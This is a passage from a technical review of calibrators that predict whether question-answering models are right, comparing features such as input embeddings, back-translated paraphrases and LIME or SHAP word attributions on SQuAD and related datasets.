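Learned predictors can have the same weakness as those untrained measures. Bulut scored each response by how often the same model's other responses to the problem were right, without reading the response. On 192,315 responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, this score had an AUROC of 0.873, even though most problems had only one other response. Published AUROCs for predictors that use a model's internal states range from 0.79 to 0.95, so problem difficulty alone could account for many of these values.

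Bulut then rebuilt one such predictor, a probe that reads a model's hidden states after only four tokens. The data had 256 responses to each of 128 maths problems. Across problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.849. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong responses to compare, its AUROC averaged 0.496, with a confidence interval of 0.466 to 0.527. A new probe trained to ignore differences between problems did little better, peaking at 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of the remaining predictive signal came from three problems. In two of them, the wrong responses were four to six times shorter than the right ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning.

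These results come from one small model working on maths, and Bulut does not claim that internal states never contain information about a particular attempt. After four tokens, most responses also don't yet contain anything that could be wrong. But *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) likewise found, for several models and benchmarks, that predictors of correctness did much worse on responses to the same question than on responses to different questions.

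*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with a classifier that read only the words of the response so far. In one version of the test, the probe's AUROC across questions was 0.131 higher than the classifier's. Among responses to the same question, the probe's AUROC was 0.655 and the classifier's was 0.611, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero. Most of the probe's advantage therefore seems to have come from information about the question.

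Other results suggest that predictors do more than recognise difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) measured a question's difficulty by how many of three other models solved it, then compared only attempts at questions of equal difficulty. Its best confidence estimate had an average AUROC of 0.79 across nine benchmarks and four models, compared with 0.74 for the models' own stated confidence. The study calculated these values separately for each benchmark, so the benchmark's identity can't have contributed. This control for difficulty is less strict than comparing responses to the same question, because three models give only four levels of difficulty, and two questions at the same level may not be equally hard for the model being tested.

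*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) measured the contributions of question and answer by varying the input to a language model fine-tuned to predict correctness. Adding the answer to the question improved this correctness model's predictions by 7% when it was trained on answers from several models, and by 4% when it was trained on answers from one. Adding the full wording of the response improved them further, so the correctness model was using the answer as well as the question.

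### Which comparison matters for abstention

When a system gives only one answer per question, as in the 2020 experiments, a calibrator can decide whether to accept or withhold it mainly by recognising hard questions. *No Answer Needed* (2025) tests the extreme case, using probes that read a language model's activations at the last token of the question, before it generates an answer. The models answered without random sampling, so the question largely determined the answer, and a probe could in principle predict an error from the question alone.

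Ranking responses to the same question matters when a system generates several and must choose one. A calibrator that cannot do this could still be very useful for abstention if it recognised which questions from new domains were difficult. Recognising the dataset is a much cruder substitute for recognising difficult questions, because it doesn't help choose which questions to answer within a domain and relies on the new domain being about as hard as the calibrator predicts.

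Difficulty is not quite the same as the chance of an error. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) looked only at maths problems that a model had solved correctly, and found that the model's answers varied more on problems that were hard for other models. A score based on this variation would give some right answers low confidence because the question was difficult, and a selective system would withhold them.

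Another check is to compare a predictor with a baseline that uses only surface features of the text. *PARALLAX* (2026) does this for detectors of hallucinations (statements fabricated by language models). It flags a high AUROC as a possible artefact if the detector beats a text-similarity baseline by less than 0.05. For the 2020 calibrator, the equivalent baseline would be a classifier with only the two lengths as features, which reached 24.6% coverage at 80% accuracy. The calibrator easily beats this baseline, but so does MaxProb.

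## Representations of the question and passage as features

The features that Kamath and colleagues used in 2020 contain almost no information about the question's content. The calibrator can't distinguish two questions about the same passage if the base model gives one-word answers to both with similar probabilities. Zhang and colleagues added the base model's internal vector representation of the question and passage, expecting this to help a calibrator recognise difficult inputs even when the base model is confident. Such inputs include questions about rare names and questions that share few words with their passages.

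### Averaging the hidden vectors

The last layer of BERT produces a vector of 768 numbers for every token in the question and passage. The base model uses these vectors, written $T_i$ above, to score where an answer starts and ends. Zhang and colleagues average them over the $n$ tokens of the input:

$$\phi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} T_i$$

The result, which they call an input example embedding, has 768 numbers no matter how long the passage is. BERT processes the question and passage together, so the embedding can also reflect how well the two match.

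Averaging removes most of the direct evidence of the base model's confidence. The raw score for an answer starting at token $i$ is $S \cdot T_i$, so the averaged embedding $\phi$ gives the mean of these scores, $S \cdot \phi$. Confidence, however, depends on how far the best token's score exceeds the others. In an input of 150 tokens, raising one token's score by 6 makes it about 400 times as likely relative to the rest but raises the mean by only 0.04. The embedding may still reflect confidence in less direct ways, but it is more likely to supplement the softmax probabilities than to duplicate them.

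The average also describes the passage more than the question. In a typical SQuAD input, the question contributes only about 7% of the vectors, although it influences the vectors of the passage tokens.

The classifier is a set of gradient-boosted trees. Boosting adds trees one at a time and fits each to the remaining errors. For the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues sampled 4,000 questions each from SQuAD and one other dataset and used 40% of them, or about 3,200, for training. They trained every calibrator five times, with different data splits and random seeds.

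### Paraphrasing by translation

Their second technique is back-translation. A translation program turns the question or passage into French or German and then back into English, which usually changes some of the wording. For example, "When did Edward return?" becomes "When did Edward come back?" The base model then processes the paraphrase, and the calibrator receives the new embedding alongside the original.

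Zhang and colleagues checked 100 paraphrased questions by hand. The meaning was the same in 71 and different in 12, and they found the other 17 hard to judge. One question asked how to write a formula in big O notation, and its paraphrase left out the notation. The translations also changed names, such as John Calvin to Jean Calvin. Using German instead of French barely changed the results.

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) had already used paraphrasing to adjust confidence, but it paraphrased the candidate answers, whereas Zhang and colleagues paraphrase the input. Their calibrator receives only the embedding of the paraphrased input, so it has no direct indication of whether the base model's answer changed. A changed answer could be a useful warning, much like a probability that varies under dropout, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it as a feature.

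### Coverage on unseen datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested each of the two calibrators on the four datasets left out of its training data. The table gives each calibrator's coverage at 80% accuracy. Neither test set contains questions from SQuAD, the only dataset used to train the base model.

| Features | Number of features | Trained on SQuAD and HotpotQA | Trained on SQuAD and Natural Questions |
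|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 1 | 38.3% | 45.9% |
| 2020 features, with dropout | 17 | 39.7% | 51.5% |
| Embedding | 768 | 41.6% | 54.3% |
| 2020 features and embedding | 785 | 42.7% | 56.5% |
| Both, plus paraphrased question | 1,553 | 42.5% | 55.9% |
| Both, plus paraphrased passage | 1,553 | 43.9% | 57.6% |

The embedding alone does better than the 2020 features, by 1.9 points in one test and 2.8 in the other. It also takes only one run of the base model, while dropout requires many. Combining the two sets of features raises coverage further, as one would expect if the embedding contains little direct information about confidence.

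A paraphrased passage raises coverage by just over one point in each test, and a paraphrased question slightly lowers it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the paraphrased passage gives the calibrator more information about the example. They don't compare it with a second embedding obtained another way, such as with dropout, so the gain may not come from the rewording. Paraphrasing both the question and the passage brought no further gain, which they attribute to noise. The paper gives no margins of error for coverage, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

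These figures aren't comparable with those of Kamath and colleagues, even for the same datasets. To answer 57.6% of questions at 80% accuracy, a base model must be right on at least 46% of the whole test set. The 2020 base model averaged 38% on the same four datasets, which would limit its coverage at 80% accuracy to about 47%. The questions must therefore have been easier for the newer base model. This may be partly because Kamath and colleagues kept only the hard HotpotQA questions, a step that Zhang and colleagues don't mention.

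The choice of classifier matters little. For calibrators trained on SQuAD and HotpotQA, coverage on unseen datasets is 42.7% with boosted trees, 42.3% with logistic regression and 41.8% with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which bases its prediction on the most similar training examples. For those trained on Natural Questions, the figures are 56.5%, 56.1% and 55.6%. Since logistic regression does almost as well as the trees, a weighted sum of the features must capture most of the useful information. The table in the paper's main text labels the SQuAD and HotpotQA results "SQuAD1.1 + NQ", but this is almost certainly an error, because the figures for boosted trees match the main results for SQuAD and HotpotQA, and the appendix also lists them under HotpotQA.

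### Where the gains transfer

Zhang and colleagues also tested calibrators on SQuAD 2.0 and on adversarial SQuAD, where passages end with a misleading sentence that resembles the question. An invented example for the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "Magnetism causes meteorites to fall."

The table compares the 2020 features with the best version that includes embeddings, again by coverage at 80% accuracy. The best version uses a paraphrased question on SQuAD 2.0 and a paraphrased passage everywhere else. "Six datasets" refers to 1,000 questions from each of the six ordinary datasets.

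| Test questions | Calibrator trained on | 2020 features | With embeddings | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD and HotpotQA | Same datasets | 40.9% | 44.3% | 3.4 |
| Four other datasets | SQuAD and HotpotQA | 39.7% | 43.9% | 4.2 |
| SQuAD and Natural Questions | Same datasets | 53.4% | 60.7% | 7.3 |
| Four other datasets | SQuAD and Natural Questions | 51.5% | 57.6% | 6.1 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | Same dataset | 25.4% | 37.3% | 11.9 |
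| Adversarial SQuAD | Six datasets | 24.7% | 27.5% | 2.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Same dataset | 31.7% | 35.9% | 4.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Six datasets | 29.6% | 32.9% | 3.3 |

On adversarial SQuAD, embeddings raise coverage by nearly 12 points for a calibrator trained on adversarial questions, but by less than 3 for one trained on ordinary questions. The amount of training data can't explain the difference, because the first calibrator had only about 800 training questions and the second was built from 6,000. The embeddings evidently contain information that predicts errors on these passages, but the calibrator doesn't learn to use it from ordinary questions.

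One possible reason is that the calibrator learns patterns that reverse in a new domain. In ordinary SQuAD, a sentence that closely matches the question usually contains the answer, so a calibrator can learn to treat a close match as a sign that the model's answer is correct. In adversarial SQuAD, the closest match may be the misleading sentence. Kamath and colleagues suspected this problem with word overlap, and 768 extra features give a calibrator many more opportunities to learn such patterns.

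The same explanation would fit the better transfer to SQuAD 2.0, where embeddings keep most of their advantage even though none of the six training datasets was designed to include unanswerable questions. A poor match between question and passage should suggest that an answer is wrong, whether or not the data includes such questions. Zhang and colleagues didn't examine which patterns their calibrators learned, so this explanation is a hypothesis.

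Embeddings help about as much on the four unseen datasets as on familiar ones. This suggests that their benefit transfers, though some of the gain on these pooled test sets could come from recognising the dataset. Recognising the dataset could help less on the adversarial test, because all its passages come from SQuAD. The later *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) reports transfer to new datasets separately for each one. Its predictor, trained on SQuAD to judge how useful a passage is to the base model, did worse on new datasets but remained competitive with other methods on three of five.

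The 12-point gain on adversarial SQuAD may also be inflated. The test set includes some unmodified passages, which Ye and Durrett removed before their experiments. Zhang and colleagues don't mention removing them. If these passages stayed in, a calibrator trained on the same mixture could score higher by detecting whether a passage had an added sentence, without judging whether that sentence had misled the base model.

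The random split could also inflate the gain. SQuAD has several questions for most paragraphs, and because the passage dominates the average, questions about the same paragraph probably have similar embeddings. A calibrator could learn that the base model did badly on a paragraph in the training set and predict errors on test questions about the same paragraph. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which studies classifiers on the hidden states of language models, guards against a similar leak by keeping all examples of the same question on one side of each split. Such leaks affect tests on familiar data much more than tests on unseen datasets.

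The coverage figures for adversarial SQuAD are also hard to reconcile with the AUROCs in the same table. The best calibrator trained on the six datasets has an AUROC of 0.551, close to chance. If the base model is right on half of the questions, a calibrator that can answer 27.5% of them at 80% accuracy should have an AUROC of about 0.67, even if it ranks answers randomly on either side of the threshold. The two figures would agree if the base model was right on nearly three quarters of the questions, but then always predicting "right" would be far more accurate than this calibrator, which is correct 54.9% of the time. The mismatch could also arise if the calibrator ranked the remaining answers worse than chance. The AUROCs still show the same contrast as the coverage figures, since the best calibrator trained on adversarial questions reaches 0.652.

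### A calibrator without access to the base model

To find out how much the base model's internals contribute, Zhang and colleagues trained another calibrator on embeddings from a standard BERT model that had not been trained on question answering. The calibrator's only input is BERT's final vector for the special token at the start of the text, which serves as a summary of the question and passage. Since the input doesn't include the base model's answer, probabilities or hidden vectors, the calibrator can learn about the base model only from the training labels, which mark its answers to a few thousand questions as right or wrong.

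The table shows calibration accuracy on unseen datasets, which is the percentage of answers that a calibrator correctly classifies as right or wrong.

| Features | Trained on SQuAD and HotpotQA | Trained on SQuAD and Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 56.8% | 61.4% |
| 2020 features, with dropout | 61.2% | 64.1% |
| Standard BERT embedding | 62.3% | 62.8% |
| Base model's embedding | 63.7% | 64.3% |

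The standard embedding does better than MaxProb in both tests. Zhang and colleagues write that it also outperforms the 2020 features in most settings, but its calibration accuracy is higher only when the calibrator is trained on SQuAD and HotpotQA. When trained on Natural Questions, the calibrator does worse with the embedding than with the 2020 features on both familiar and unseen datasets.

Its coverage at 80% accuracy on unseen datasets is 40.3% after training on SQuAD and HotpotQA, between the figures for the 2020 features and the base model's embedding. The appendix gives 57.6% after training on Natural Questions, but this figure is unreliable because the same table lists the base model's embedding at 59.3%, five points higher than in the main results.

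Calibration accuracy can be misleading when right and wrong answers are not equally common. The 2020 base model was right on about 37% of questions in the four datasets used to test the HotpotQA calibrator, so always predicting "wrong" for that model would be correct about 63% of the time, slightly better than the 62.3% in the table. Zhang and colleagues don't report their own base model's accuracy on these datasets, so it isn't clear whether their calibrator beats a constant guess. *Re-Examining Calibration* (Si, Min and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem with error measures averaged over all answers, which the more common class can dominate. It proposes averaging the error separately over right and wrong answers and giving the two averages equal weight.

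AUROC doesn't depend on how common right answers are. On the same test set, it is 0.565 for MaxProb, 0.607 for the 2020 features and 0.626 for the standard embedding. The question and passage therefore contain information about whether the base model will be right, even without its answer.

### What the input can reveal

This calibrator could have learned to recognise difficult questions. A question about a date is harder when the passage contains several dates, and a question that shares no words with its passage is harder to match to the right sentence. Patterns like these could transfer to new datasets because they affect most extractive models in similar ways.

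The calibrator could also have learned about topics. If the base model often fails on passages about chemistry, giving those passages low scores would help on any dataset with similar passages, but it wouldn't help with subjects missing from the training data. A third possibility is that the calibrator learned to recognise each dataset from its style and format, such as the statements that SearchQA uses instead of questions or the tables in Natural Questions. The pooled results can't distinguish between these explanations.

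Replacing the standard embedding with the base model's own raises calibration accuracy on unseen datasets by only 1.4 or 1.5 points. Another network may therefore be able to extract much of the useful information in the base model's embedding from the input. The comparison isn't exact, since one embedding is an average over all tokens and the other comes from a single token. Both embeddings also come from versions of BERT, and a BERT embedding might predict the errors of a very different base model less well.

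Calibrators that read only the input are now common for large language models, where researchers call them assessors. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for assessors that does not allow them to use the language model's output. A system can therefore skip running the model on questions it would probably get wrong, and a wrong but persuasive answer can't influence the assessor. The paper also cites a 2022 experiment in which language models learned to predict their own success from the question alone, but struggled to do so on unfamiliar tasks.

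An assessor's features can also describe difficulty explicitly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates each question on 18 scales, each measuring one kind of demand. The study reports that an assessor using these ratings, plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, predicts success well on new tasks and benchmarks. A demand level is meant to mean the same thing in every dataset, but training an embedding doesn't ensure that a given value indicates the same difficulty in *Jeopardy!* clues as in questions about Wikipedia.

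## Explanations of the model's prediction as features

Embeddings describe the question and passage, but they don't show which words led the base model to its answer. Ye and Durrett built a calibrator that uses this information. They estimate how much each word contributed to the prediction, add up the contributions of words of the same kind, such as proper nouns in the question, and give the totals to a random forest. The method uses only the base model's outputs, so it also works for models that companies offer online without releasing the weights.

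### Measuring the contribution of each word

An attribution is a number that measures how much one input token contributed to a prediction. Two closely related methods, LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) and SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), compute attributions by masking parts of the input, recording how the base model's output changes, and fitting a linear function to the results.

Let $z$ be a list of $n$ zeros and ones, where $z_i = 0$ means that a mask replaces token $i$. Let $f(z)$ be the base model's output for that masked input, such as the probability of its original answer. The linear function is

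$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z_i$$

and the methods choose the weights $\phi$ that minimise

$$\sum_{z \in Z} \pi(z)\,\big[f(z) - g(z)\big]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $Z$ is a random sample of masked inputs, $\pi(z)$ sets how much each one counts, and $\Omega$ penalises large weights. The weight $\phi_i$ is the attribution of token $i$, which is roughly the amount that its presence adds to the output, averaged over different ways of masking the other tokens.

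As an invented example, suppose that only two words can be masked. The answer has a probability of 0.90 with both words present, 0.60 with only the first, 0.50 with only the second and 0.20 with neither. Ignoring the penalty, the weights $\phi_0 = 0.20$, $\phi_1 = 0.40$ and $\phi_2 = 0.30$ fit all four values exactly. Now suppose that either word alone is enough for a probability of 0.90. A linear function can't represent words that substitute for each other in this way. If all four inputs count equally, the best linear fit gives each word a weight of 0.35 and predicts an impossible probability of 1.075 for the intact input.

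LIME and SHAP differ in $\pi(z)$. LIME gives the most weight to inputs that are close to the original. SHAP uses

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of unmasked tokens. With this choice, the attributions approximate Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among the players who earned it together. With ten tokens, an input with one unmasked token has 70 times the weight of an input with five. Ye and Durrett suspect that this makes SHAP less suitable for question answering, because a passage with nearly every word masked is hardly a meaningful input.

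### From attributions to features

A calibrator can't easily use the raw attributions, because their number varies with the length of the input. Ye and Durrett therefore label each token with properties. One is its segment, which is the question, the passage or the predicted answer. The other combines the segment with one of 25 parts of speech, as in "proper noun in the question". If $V(x_i)$ is the set of properties of token $i$, the feature for a property $v$ is the total attribution of the tokens that have it:

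$$F(v) = \sum_{i\,:\,v \in V(x_i)} \phi_i$$

The three segments and 75 combinations give 78 features.

In another invented example, a passage says that Edward returned to York in 1471, and a misleading sentence added at the end says that Richard returned to Lincoln in 1520. The question is "When did Edward return to York?" The table shows what the attributions might look like when the base model answers correctly and when the added sentence misleads it.

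| Question token | Answer "1471" | Answer "1520" |
|---|---|---|
| When | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| did | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Edward | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| return | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| to | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| York | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| **Proper nouns in the question** | **0.40** | **0.05** |
| **Whole question** | **0.63** | **0.58** |

The wrong answer depends mostly on the verb and hardly at all on the proper nouns. The total attribution of the proper nouns would therefore help a calibrator, but their count would not, because the question contains two in both cases.

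Misleading sentences in adversarial SQuAD typically contain the wrong names, and the most important feature of Ye and Durrett's calibrator for that dataset was attribution to proper nouns in the question. This feature was also among the top five for TriviaQA and HotpotQA, where the base model's highest probability ranked first. The rankings don't show whether high attribution raised or lowered the calibrator's confidence in an answer.

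### What attributions add to the other features

Ye and Durrett trained their base model, RoBERTa (a pre-trained model similar to BERT), on SQuAD. They trained each calibrator on 500 labelled questions from one target dataset and tested it on the remaining questions, so it could not score higher by distinguishing between datasets. They averaged the results over 20 random splits.

The table gives the area under the curve of F1 against coverage, where higher is better. A random ranking has an expected area equal to the base model's average F1. Each calibrator below the MaxProb row adds features to the previous one, except the SHAP version, which replaces the LIME attributions with SHAP attributions.

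| Confidence score | Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 68.0 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| MaxProb | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Seven features from 2020 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| With counts of each property | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| With LIME attributions | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| With SHAP attributions | 82.9 | 78.2 | 77.8 |

The row with counts uses the same 78 properties but only counts the tokens that have each one, which separates the effect of the properties from that of the attributions. Counts change the area by 0.6, 1.0 and −0.2 points on the three datasets. LIME attributions then add 6.4, 1.1 and 1.6 points, with standard deviations across the splits of 1.4, 0.2 and 0.4. On TriviaQA, about half of the improvement over the 2020 features therefore comes from describing the text rather than explaining the prediction.

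The gain on adversarial SQuAD is large partly because MaxProb does so badly there. It is only about three points better than a random ranking, so the base model is nearly as confident when the added sentence misleads it as when it is right. Among the 25% of answers with the highest confidence, the average F1 is 72.4 for MaxProb, 82.9 with counts and 92.3 with LIME. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, LIME improves on the counts by only 1.2 and 2.2 points at the same coverage. These two datasets are a better guide to performance on ordinary unfamiliar questions, because adversarial SQuAD consists of passages altered in one way that attributions are well suited to detect.

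Ye and Durrett also tested the method on natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They trained the base model on a general dataset, MNLI, and then applied it to QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question. The base model's accuracy on QNLI was about 50%, no better than guessing. Calibrator accuracy was 56.7% with the base model's probabilities, 74.0% with counts and 75.0% with LIME. The counts for this task included words shared by the two sentences. QNLI has only two answers, so predicting whether the base model is right is equivalent to doing the task. The calibrator had mostly learned to do the task from word overlap, and the explanations added little.

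### Transfer to a dataset without labels

Ye and Durrett next trained a calibrator on one target dataset and tested it on another, with no labelled questions from the second.

| Trained on | Tested on | MaxProb | 2020 features | With counts | With LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 75.7 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 77.0 |
| HotpotQA | TriviaQA | 76.7 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 77.9 |
| TriviaQA | Adversarial SQuAD | 70.9 | 70.5 | 67.1 | 69.3 |
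| HotpotQA | Adversarial SQuAD | 70.9 | 70.6 | 69.1 | 68.8 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA | 76.7 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 72.9 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | HotpotQA | 75.7 | 75.1 | 74.1 | 71.4 |

When the LIME calibrator is trained on TriviaQA and tested on HotpotQA, or the reverse, it keeps more than half of the advantage over MaxProb that it has when trained on labels from the test dataset. However, it beats the 2020 features by only 0.3 points in one direction and 0.9 in the other, and Ye and Durrett give no margins of error for these results.

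Every calibrator does worse than MaxProb when it is transferred to or from adversarial SQuAD, and in all four cases the LIME version is worse than the version with the 2020 features. Ye and Durrett find this unsurprising, given how artificial the adversarial passages are. But it casts some doubt on the idea that the calibrator learns a general rule about reasoning. If ignoring the names in a question were a sign of error everywhere, a calibrator trained on TriviaQA should have done well on passages designed to exploit this mistake, because it relies on that feature. The amount of attribution that goes with a right answer may differ between datasets, or other features may have caused the forest's errors.

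### Mixed test sets

Ye and Durrett used the mixed setting of Kamath and colleagues. They trained calibrators on 1,000 questions from SQuAD and 1,000 from a known dataset, then tested them on equal numbers of questions from SQuAD and an unknown dataset. The calibrator that used LIME explanations had the highest area under the curve for every pair of known and unknown datasets.

| Known | Unknown | MaxProb | 2020 features | With counts | With LIME |
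|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Adversarial SQuAD | 85.0 | 85.6 | 85.3 | 90.9 |
| HotpotQA | Adversarial SQuAD | 85.0 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 91.7 |
| TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 87.6 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 92.1 |
| HotpotQA | TriviaQA | 88.7 | 91.4 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA | 88.7 | 89.5 | 90.6 | 91.7 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | HotpotQA | 87.5 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 91.9 |

The 2020 features barely improve on MaxProb when adversarial SQuAD is the unknown dataset, because passage and answer lengths can't separate adversarial questions from ordinary ones. The added sentence changes a passage's length by less than SQuAD passages already vary, and the false answer is likely to be about as long as the true one. A calibrator that has learned from TriviaQA to give lower scores to questions with long passages will therefore score adversarial and ordinary questions similarly.

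Attributions raise the area by about five points in these two tests, but the gain could come from detecting wrong answers or from detecting altered passages. The base model's average F1 is 92.2 on SQuAD and 68.0 on the adversarial version. Ranking every SQuAD question above every adversarial one, with random order within each group, would give an area of about 88.5, well above MaxProb. The LIME calibrator exceeds this, but it also receives the softmax probabilities, which help to rank answers within SQuAD. Scoring the same calibrator on the adversarial half alone would distinguish between the two explanations.

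Counts helped mainly when there were two kinds of passage to tell apart, which suggests that recognising altered passages can matter. They raised the area from 88.8 to 91.5 when both training and testing used a mixture of SQuAD and adversarial SQuAD, but added only 0.6 points on adversarial questions alone. LIME raised the area on the mixture further, to 94.5.

### Fewer labels, or fine-tuning instead

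With only 100 labelled questions from the target dataset, the LIME calibrator still outperforms MaxProb on all three datasets. Its area is 78.7 on adversarial SQuAD, 77.2 on TriviaQA and 76.5 on HotpotQA. It leads by less than a point on the last two, but the calibrators without attributions fall below MaxProb there.

A developer with access to the base model could instead use the labelled questions to train it further. The table compares further training with the LIME calibrator, using 500 questions for each.

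| | Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1, original base model | 68.0 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| Average F1, fine-tuned base model | 84.3 | 64.0 | 70.8 |
| Area, original model with LIME calibrator | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Area, fine-tuned model with MaxProb | 92.7 | 77.6 | 82.5 |

Fine-tuning does much better than the calibrator on two of the three datasets, mainly because it corrects wrong answers. On TriviaQA, it corrects few, and the calibrator leads by 1.1 points because it ranks answers better. Fine-tuning on one dataset can also hurt performance on another. A model fine-tuned on HotpotQA had an area under the curve of 74.0 on TriviaQA, compared with 77.9 for the LIME calibrator trained on the same questions. Like Kamath and colleagues, Ye and Durrett did not fit a calibrator to the fine-tuned models.

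Developers who can train the base model can also use attributions during that training. Li, Hu and Chen (2022), in *Calibration Meets Explanation*, use them to make a model less confident when no words strongly support any of the possible answers. They report lower calibration error in every setting they tried, but lower calibration error doesn't guarantee a better ranking of answers by confidence.

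### Computing attributions for less

Ye and Durrett ran the base model on 2,048 masked inputs for each question, nearly 70 times as many as the 30 dropout runs per question in the 2020 experiments. They acknowledge that this limits the method, and suggest that it suits users who pay for access to a model rather than for each query.

Masking phrases or sentences instead of words would leave fewer weights to estimate. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes word-level attribution as highly inefficient for long texts and presents a tool that lets users group words into larger units. But a phrase can contain both a name and a verb, so a calibrator based on parts of speech would need different properties.

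Attributions can be computed much faster with access to the base model's internals. *CATfOOD* (Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych, 2023) repeated the experiment with a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD and 500 training examples for each calibrator. It compared SHAP with methods that use attention scores or gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. SHAP attributions took three to four days per experiment to compute, while the other methods took one to two hours. The table gives the reported area for four of the scores, including one on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions written by experts.

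| Features | Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | NewsQA | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's confidence | 68.5 | 58.3 | 74.0 | 70.1 | 71.3 | 72.1 |
| SHAP | 84.3 | 71.8 | 75.5 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 76.8 |
| Attention scaled by gradients | 78.1 | 71.9 | 74.5 | 77.7 | 76.2 | 78.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 77.9 | 72.2 | 74.6 | 77.7 | 76.2 | 77.0 |

SHAP is clearly ahead only on adversarial SQuAD. On the other five datasets, it beats the best of the methods that need less compute by at most a point, and on BioASQ it is 1.3 points worse. The comparison has no row for counts, so the gap between confidence and SHAP doesn't show how much the attributions contributed. On adversarial SQuAD, the methods that need less compute score about the same as Ye and Durrett's calibrator with counts alone, which had an area of 77.4, so their attributions may have added very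 little there, although the base models differ.

Sachdeva and colleagues also argue that summing attributions by part of speech discards the meaning of the words. For some base models, they therefore gave the calibrator an extra vector summarising the most important words in the passage and answer. In one typical case, this raised the area with SHAP from 85.4 to 88.4 on adversarial SQuAD, but changed it by at most 0.1 on the other five datasets.

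### Do attributions have to be faithful?

An attribution is faithful if it reflects how the model produced its output. There are good reasons to doubt that LIME and SHAP attributions are always faithful. The linear fit fails when words substitute for each other, as in the earlier example, and the results depend on which masked inputs the method samples. The model's behaviour on heavily masked text may also be a poor guide to its behaviour on ordinary text.

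The last problem is worse for some models than for others. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) masked words in news articles and counted how often the result was more unusual, according to the model's probabilities, than 99% of the original texts. This happened at most 1.5% of the time for a version of the language model Gemma fine-tuned on the task, but 86% to 98% of the time for a version trained to follow general instructions. The problem is probably milder for Ye and Durrett's base model than for a chatbot, because their model was fine-tuned on question answering and RoBERTa's pre-training consists of filling in masked words.

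Unfaithful attributions can still be useful features. A calibrator needs features that correlate with whether answers are correct, which can be tested directly on held-out questions. Sachdeva and colleagues found that the most useful attributions were not the most faithful by one common measure, how much the answer's probability falls after masking the words with the highest attributions. On adversarial SQuAD, the fall was 0.34 for SHAP and 0.38 for integrated gradients, but SHAP gave a better calibrator by more than six points.

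The objection does weaken the claim that the calibrator checks the base model's reasoning. LIME's 2,048 runs also measure how easily the answer's probability falls when words are missing, which is similar to what dropout measures. The attributions could be useful mainly because they contain this information. A fair control would give the calibrator the mean and variance of the probability over the same masked inputs, without assigning credit to particular words. Ye and Durrett left out the dropout features, so their results don't rule out this explanation.

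### Explanations and generative models

Large language models can explain their answers in words, which takes far less compute than running a model thousands of times on masked inputs. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested such explanations on an adversarial version of HotpotQA with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. They prompted the model to write a short explanation before its answer and checked whether the passages supported the explanation. Judging an answer correct exactly when its explanation was supported would have been right 80% of the time, while the model's accuracy was 62%.

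Those judgements came from people. As an automatic substitute, the calibrator uses word overlap. For an explanation $\mathcal{E}$ made up of sentences $E$, and a set of paragraphs $\mathcal{P}$, the score is

$$v = \min_{E \in \mathcal{E}}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \frac{|E \cap P|}{|E|}$$

which is the share of a sentence's words found in the best-matching paragraph, for the sentence with the lowest share. A linear model combines this score with the answer's probability. The area under the curve of accuracy against coverage rose from 64.4 without a calibrator to 68.8 with one trained on 64 labelled examples. A calibrator that used a RoBERTa embedding instead of the overlap score reached 66.1. Both results varied by about three points between training samples, so the difference between them is uncertain.

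Word overlap is a crude test of factuality because a single wrong number barely lowers it. In one case, the model wrote in its explanation that a manga series had 64 chapters, but the relevant paragraph gave 24, and a misleading paragraph gave 64 for another title.

Other researchers have applied word attributions to generated answers. *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (2023) trained a recurrent network, which can read inputs of any length, on the attribution of every question token to the first token of the answer. *Usable XAI* (2024) used attributions to find the sentences that most influenced the language model Vicuna-7B, then gave those sentences and the model's response to a classifier that predicted whether the response was correct. When the response was correct, the selected sentences more closely matched the evidence that people had marked. *DioR*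 (2025) treated attribution spread thinly over many question words as a sign that the answer might be false.

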